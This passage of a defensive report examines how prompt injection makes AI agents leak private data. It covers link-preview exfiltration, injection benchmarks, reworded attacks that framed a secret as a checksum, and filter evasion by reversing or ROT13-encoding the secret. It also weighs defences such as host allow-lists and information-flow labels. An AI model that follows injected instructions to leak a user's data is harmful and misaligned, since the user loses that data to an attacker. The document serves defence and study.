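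By December, Atlassian had two switches for Rovo. According to *Manage web access for Rovo*, "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. An administrator can't enable search without access. The "Web access" switch appears to cover the action PromptArmor exploited, but Atlassian does not say when it added the switch or whether turning it off prevents this leak. Atlassian also warns that disabling web access may not block a connected tool.

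An administrator could have found the original gap without an attack by turning web search off, asking Rovo to open a page on a server her company controls, and checking the server's log for the visit. Repeating the test for each connected tool would show how much the newer switch blocks.

She could also have limited what Rovo was able to read. Varonis advises companies to disconnect services they don't use and to keep Rovo from reading legal, personnel and financial material. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* explains that if a site has several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat remain available until the administrator blocks Rovo in all of them.

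### Link previews in messaging apps

Many people now talk to AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack or Telegram. When someone posts a link, the app often fetches the page to show its title and a small picture, which is called a *link preview* or "unfurling". The app does the same when an AI agent posts the link.

If a hostile document gets the agent to write private data into a link, the preview sends that data to the attacker as soon as the answer appears. The user doesn't have to click, because the messaging app opens the link automatically to build the preview. A rule that stopped the agent from opening outside addresses wouldn't prevent this, because the agent only writes a message.

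Rehberger had warned about this in August 2024 in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. He used a simple program to post a link to Slack and found a visit from Slack's preview software in his server's log. Slack's documentation confirmed that Slack fetched links by default, including those posted by apps. Willison (2024), writing under the same title, said he had not thought of this kind of leak before, although he had been collecting similar cases for more than a year.

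The app's developer can stop Slack's link previews from leaking data automatically by setting both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false in each message. An attacker may still get the data if someone clicks a link.

Eighteen months later, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that the problem remained. Its main example was OpenClaw, an agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and can work with a user's files and other services. OpenClaw was exposed by default when used through Telegram, but users could prevent the leak by adding `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section of its configuration file.

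PromptArmor also set up a website where people could test their own combination of agent and messaging app. Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click* lists the results. OpenClaw was exposed in Telegram and Discord but appeared safer in WhatsApp. In Slack, the bot for the programming tool Cursor was exposed, while the Claude app appeared safer. The risk therefore depends on both the agent and the messaging app.

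Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, accounted for the largest share of the recorded previews, though this may only be because more people tested it. The website recorded whether a preview request arrived and what data it contained. This was enough to establish that previews could transmit data, but not to measure how often a hostile document would cause an agent to use them that way.

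The mechanism is nevertheless the best confirmed of the three, because Rehberger had observed it independently and Slack had documented it. The attack on OpenClaw itself has less support. VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* says the vendor had not confirmed it, although OpenClaw's documentation warned that someone could manipulate an agent with access to sensitive files into leaking them. PromptArmor reports that neither OpenClaw nor Telegram had responded and that the default had not changed, so users had to change the setting themselves.

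PromptArmor thinks messaging companies should let developers control link previews, and that agent developers should use those controls or pass the choice on to users. It also wants messaging apps to offer separate preview settings for each channel, so that a company could turn previews off only where an agent posts. For now, an administrator who adds someone else's agent to Slack may depend on its developer having set both options. She can check by having the agent post a link to a server her company controls and, without clicking the link, looking for a visit in the server's log.

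According to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security company Check Point found that web-page previews in ChatGPT's desktop app could also leak chats, even with Lockdown Mode on, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

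## Three general defences put to the test

Most repairs so far have each blocked one way for data to leave one product. Three broader defences could apply to any assistant. A developer can train the model to refuse injected instructions, restrict where the assistant may send data, or label each piece of data and have software track the labels as the assistant works. Researchers have tested all three, but on different models and against different attacks, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

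### Training the model to refuse

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model, describing the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

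| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The figures for OpenAI's models come from a competitor's document, although the benchmark is Gray Swan's. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, so a newer and more capable model is not necessarily much harder to mislead.

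Anthropic has released several models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model to date on the same kind of external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has improved too. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest pair on 9 November, more than three months after Opus 5 came out.

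A model's resistance to attack also depends on its task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

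The perfect coding score did not hold in a later test. A Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 per cent of single attempts in coding tasks, and safeguards reduced that rate to 2.09 per cent (VentureBeat). The attacker and the environment may have changed between the tests, and the newer model was probably no weaker than the old one.

For browser agents, Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of its training. Opus 5 was later tested in 129 browser scenarios, and no attack succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result from a small sample. Attackers don't choose sites at random, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the web, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3 per cent of all scenarios, at the 95 per cent confidence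 level.

### How a low rate adds up

The earlier calculation for 100 readers of the steel article follows a general formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and *n* attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, the formula gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent over 100 attempts and 86 per cent over 1,000. An attacker who can send emails for free may well make that many attempts.

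But real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that older model at three points, so the formula can be checked against them.

| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one assistant in 100 always obeys and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks an assistant at random then has a 1 per cent chance of success, whether they make one attempt or 100, because every attempt on the same assistant has the same result.

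The same applies when many people's assistants read one hostile page. They all read the same wording and may all use the same model, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. The attacker more often gets nothing and occasionally gets a great deal, but the average number of leaks is still *n* × *p*.

Attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts if the attacker learns from failures. Readers therefore can't infer much about a real product from a published success rate unless they also know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and what the agent was doing at the time.

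### One secret and one permitted host

OpenAI compares an AI agent with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it also uses software to cap refunds. Restricting where an agent can send data serves the same purpose.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared this restriction with several other defences in a laboratory. Their agent held an invented secret token that it was allowed to send to only one host (the server named in a web address). The user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent then took a single action, either posting data to an address or replying to the user. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so no data left the machine.

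Each trial used two versions of the page, one clean and one with injected instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the injected one. This rules out leaks that would have happened without the injection.

The researchers tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on six models, with 10 or 20 trials of each. GPT-4o never leaked the secret in 200 trials. They then rewrote one of the ten attacks so that the page never appeared to ask for a secret. Some versions presented the token as a routine part of the job, such as a checksum or a configuration value. Others gave the attacker's host a name similar to that of the permitted host.

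| Model | Leaks, openly worded attacks | Leaks, reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Two of the reworded attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in all 20 trials. Telling the model to keep the token confidential made little difference. The reworded attacks succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time without that instruction and 31.9 per cent in a separate run with it. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the injected step as part of its task, rather than overcoming a reluctance to disclose the secret. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the source of a text largely by its style.

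Small changes of wording greatly affected whether an attack succeeded. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of one of their strongest attacks and tried each ten times on GPT-4o. Individual paraphrases succeeded between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, averaging 52 per cent. An attacker who tried three different paraphrases would have succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent under the formula for independent attempts, because she wouldn't repeat a wording that had already failed. Finding a new kind of pretext that worked was much harder, and all thirteen that the researchers tried failed in 130 trials.

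None of the six models is recent, and four are small, so these rates do not predict how Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would do. The researchers also tried some of the reworded pages on the ChatGPT product. The secret did not leak in any of the 48 valid trials, but they could not tell which part of ChatGPT was responsible. They connected no outside services and checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, so the test did not cover the routes that ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent used.

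### Which defences held

Rahman and Kim tested some of the defences on GPT-4o and others on an agent built with Llama 3.1 8B. With no defence, the reworded attacks succeeded against the Llama agent 21.2 per cent of the time.

| Defence | Tested on | Leaks with reworded attacks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed confidentiality instruction | GPT-4o | 0% | 48.8% when it lacked the phrase "in any form" |
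| Filter that looks for the secret in outgoing data, including encoded forms | GPT-4o | 0% with encodings it knew | 100% with one it did not know |
| Separate input channel for the page | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | Model still followed the page |
| SecAlign, a training method | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | Model still followed the page |
| List of permitted hosts | Not model-dependent | 0% | Blocks legitimate traffic to other hosts |
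| Planner that never sees the page, with a separate reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | Suits tasks that need no replanning |

SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions that arrive in a channel reserved for data. It worked in a check with a standard injection of the kind it was designed for, where the model without this training complied 20 times out of 20 and the SecAlign model never did. However, it did not protect against an attack that looked like part of the model's task.

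Rahman and Kim decline to rank the defences that failed, because identical runs gave different results. One GPT-4o set-up leaked in 51 of 160 trials the first time and 64 of 160 the second. They call that a swing of about 13 points, but it is 13 trials, or about 8 percentage points. Random variation therefore explains less of the gap between 21.2 and 38.8 per cent than they suggest. The separate channel didn't bring this model's leak rate near zero and may have increased it.

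The first version of the filter looked for the exact token, and the attacker got past it by having the model write the token backwards. The second version also undid reversal and several common encodings, but in every trial it missed the token when it was encoded with ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. A filter of this kind has to recognise the secret, and the attacker can keep changing the form in which the secret appears.

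A list of permitted hosts doesn't depend on recognising anything in the message, so encoding the secret doesn't help the attacker. The zero in the table follows from the defence's design and is not an experimental finding. The same is largely true of the planner and reader, because the reader never holds the secret and the planner never reads the attacker's page. The researchers report one planner failure in 100 trials of the openly worded attacks, but elsewhere in the paper they give that result as zero.

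The test did not cover assistants that can send data more than once. The agent took one action and stopped, so it could not retry after a refusal or split the token across several messages. A list of hosts would still block each of those messages, but a filter that looks for the whole token might miss them all.

### A secret that may go to one host but not another

The user's task did not require the token, so software could safely treat any copy sent to an unlisted host as a leak. Rahman and Kim describe a harder and more realistic case, in which the agent must send the secret to host A to do its job but must never send it to host B. They leave this case for later work.

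A list containing only host A is enough unless the agent also needs to contact host B. Suppose Marta's assistant sends her draft contract to her lawyer and also writes to the steel seller about delivery dates. Both addresses have to be on the list, so the list cannot stop the assistant from sending the seller the contract. To prevent that, the software would have to identify which messages contain material from the contract, and a filter that looks for the contract's text would miss a paraphrase or an encoded number.

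Rahman and Kim propose marking the secret when it enters the session, along with everything the agent derives from it. The software can then check the mark without recognising the content. It must also identify who will receive the data, which isn't always clear from the host, as Claudy Day showed.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Information-flow control* means marking data and restricting where the marked data may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which every piece of data has two labels. The trust label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The secrecy label is "public" or "secret".

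Microsoft researchers built these labels into an experimental agent called FIDES. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more precise secrecy label, which lists the people allowed to read the data. Such a label suits the case of host A and host B, because the contract's label can include the lawyer and leave out the seller.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. It is trusted only if both pieces were trusted, and only people who were allowed to read both may read it. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two sets of permitted readers, then

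readers of the combination = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read the other, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before an outgoing call, such as sending an email, ordinary software checks two rules:

- *Trust.* The decision to make the call, and what the call contains, must come from trusted data only.
- *Secrecy.* Everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

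The secrecy rule alone doesn't stop an injected instruction from taking effect, but it keeps the instruction from sending data to anyone who isn't entitled to it. The trust rule alone would let the assistant send a secret to a stranger if no outsider had influenced the decision, in which case the developers could assume that the user wanted it sent. An agent that enforces both rules gives the strongest protection and refuses the most requests.

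### The contract, the article and the email tool

Suppose Marta's company drafted the contract, so it is trusted, and only she and her lawyer may read it. The article about the steel market is public but untrusted, because a stranger wrote it. Marta's request is trusted and contains nothing secret. In a plain agent, the model reads everything in one context, so whatever it writes gets that context's combined label.

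| In the context with Marta's request | Trust | Permitted readers | Email to the lawyer | Email to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Trusted | Marta, lawyer | Allowed | Blocked by secrecy rule |
| Article | Untrusted | Everyone | Blocked by trust rule | Blocked by trust rule |
| Contract and article | Untrusted | Marta, lawyer | Blocked by trust rule | Blocked by both rules |

The bottom row includes the attack. If the article contains an instruction to email Marta's price limit to the seller, the software blocks the email because the seller may not read anything derived from the contract. It does so whether or not the model treated the instruction as genuine, and however the model encoded the number.

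But the software also blocks emails to the lawyer, even if Marta asked for them. Once the article is in the context, the software can't determine whether Marta or the article's author prompted an email.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping the article out of the context. Willison proposed the underlying idea, the *dual LLM pattern*, in 2023. One model, the planner, decides which tools to call. A second, isolated model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If Marta asks for a summary of the article to go to her lawyer, FIDES proceeds as follows:

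1. The planner calls the browsing tool. The software stores the article's text under a label such as "page 1" and shows the planner only the label.
2. The planner asks the isolated model to summarise "page 1". The software stores the summary in the same way, and marks it as untrusted.
3. The planner calls the email tool with the lawyer's address, which it took from Marta's request, and gives "summary 1" as the message. The software inserts the text as it sends the email.

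The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading any of the article. A developer can therefore relax the trust rule for the body of an email while keeping it for the recipient and the decision to send. The hidden instruction can still make the isolated model write a false or empty summary, but it can't redirect the email.

FIDES hides a tool's result only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. In the researchers' tests, it hid results this way for untrusted data but not for secret data, where it relied on the secrecy rule.

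Marta could also have the isolated model compare the article's prices with her contract. The result would be untrusted, and only Marta and her lawyer would be allowed to read it, so it could go into an email to the lawyer but not one to the seller.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, takes the separation further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planner writes a Python program that fixes the order of the tool calls and passes untrusted data to an isolated model. Text on a web page can change a value inside the program, but it can't add a step. The ACE system for apps uses a similar principle, and giving each app a separate context also keeps text from one source away from decisions about another.

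### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and Slack settings. AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, and the researchers paired every task with every goal in the same setting.

After excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, the researchers found that an ordinary agent had carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES with its rules switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from requesting the hidden text. With the rules on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo counted three successes, but the researchers rejected them after reviewing them by hand.

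The ordinary agent also carried out no attacks once it had to obey the rules. The rules provided the security, and hiding text from the planner served mainly to let the agent complete more tasks under them. These are the completion rates when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
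| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was working under the same rules. With GPT-4o, FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent, which is what most people use.

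The perfect security score also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. The company running a real assistant would have to guess which fields attackers might use, or mark nearly everything from outside as untrusted and accept more refusals.

FIDES treats the user's messages and the tools' descriptions as trustworthy, so it would not guard against hostile text pasted by the user or a rewritten connector description. The researchers also treated replies to the user as harmless and checked only tool calls. To stop a leak like EchoLeak, an assistant that displays pictures would need to apply the rules to its replies too, which the design allows.

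*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure in AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Rahman and Kim describe the drop as substantially larger on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Both can be true, since an average over many tasks hides a larger drop on the difficult ones. Rahman and Kim's simplified version of CaMeL, the planner and reader in the earlier table, produced a good summary in nine of ten trials, but they point out that summarising one page is an easy case.

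### When everything becomes restricted

Labels only become more restrictive as an agent combines data. After a long session, an agent without hidden variables has usually read something untrusted and something secret, and can then send almost nothing. This is why the ordinary agent's average fell from 84 to 42 per cent.

Instead of hiding text completely, a defence can reveal only a little of it. The planner in FIDES can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The answer is still untrusted, but one bit is too small to contain an instruction, so a developer may decide to let the planner act on it. An attacker can still cause an unwanted meeting. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their AgentDojo tests, where they found it unnecessary for most tasks.

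Another approach is to spread the label only when the answer depends on the labelled text. The software can work out which parts of the context influenced an answer, then have the model write the answer again from those parts alone. If the article contributed nothing, the new answer doesn't inherit its label. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this kind of permissive analysis among the ways to let agents read untrusted text while blocking particular dangerous actions. The approach makes the software slower and more complicated, and it doesn't help if the answer depends on the article.

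### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

When Marta researches the steel market, the pages she needs depend on what she reads in earlier ones, so a planner that never sees the pages can't determine which ones she will need. Costa and colleagues classified 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks as depending on what the agent reads, but 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks. The share is probably higher still in open-ended browsing.

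FIDES can handle some of these by having the isolated model choose from a fixed list of next steps. This works for sorting email into meetings, replies and messages to forward, but less well for following links, because an address on a stranger's page is untrusted text. Prismata decides what a browser agent may use as each page arrives, so it doesn't need a complete plan, but it doesn't track private data.

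More capable models help. OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent, mostly because it was better at using hidden variables, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning. But some failures don't depend on the model. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a payment. The trust rule forbids this if an outsider could have written the file. Even a better model can't establish whether a bill is genuine, so somebody has to vouch for it.

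The travel results suggest that web research could be protected with less loss of function. The rules let many of the travel tools run on untrusted text as long as no private data went to the wrong person, and the ordinary agent completed 73 per cent of tasks with the rules on. Strangers' pages could likewise be allowed to steer Marta's research freely if the session contained nothing private, but that condition fails once she adds her contract.

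### Decisions that reveal data

Labels do not fully prevent leaks like ZombieAgent's, in which the agent's choices reveal the data. Suppose a developer lets the planner learn from Marta's contract only whether the seller's price is within her limit. If it is, the planner opens the seller's order page. Otherwise, it stops. The request contains only a public address, but the seller learns from its arrival that Marta would pay his price.

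Costa and colleagues accept this. FIDES guarantees a property called *explicit secrecy*, which concerns two situations, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their private data. If *g* is the effect of one particular sequence of steps, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also look the same to the outsider. So the steps themselves may not copy private data to where an outsider can see it. The definition doesn't cover which sequence the agent chose, so an outsider who can observe that choice may learn something about the private data.

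A stricter property, *non-interference*, would also cover the choice, but enforcing it would require blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive, and note the same compromise in browsers and in TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones.

How much data leaks this way depends on who designs the choices. In ZombieAgent, the model that read the attacker's list of addresses also chose among them. In FIDES, the planner would not see such a list. The questions come from the planner, and the attacker can at most influence the isolated model's answers. But data can still leak if a developer lets the planner act on many small answers, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to encode a six-digit login code.

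Limiting the number of such answers in a session would cap how much information they can leak. The limit would not cover leaks through the timing of the agent's actions or the size of its network messages, which Costa and colleagues leave out of their model.
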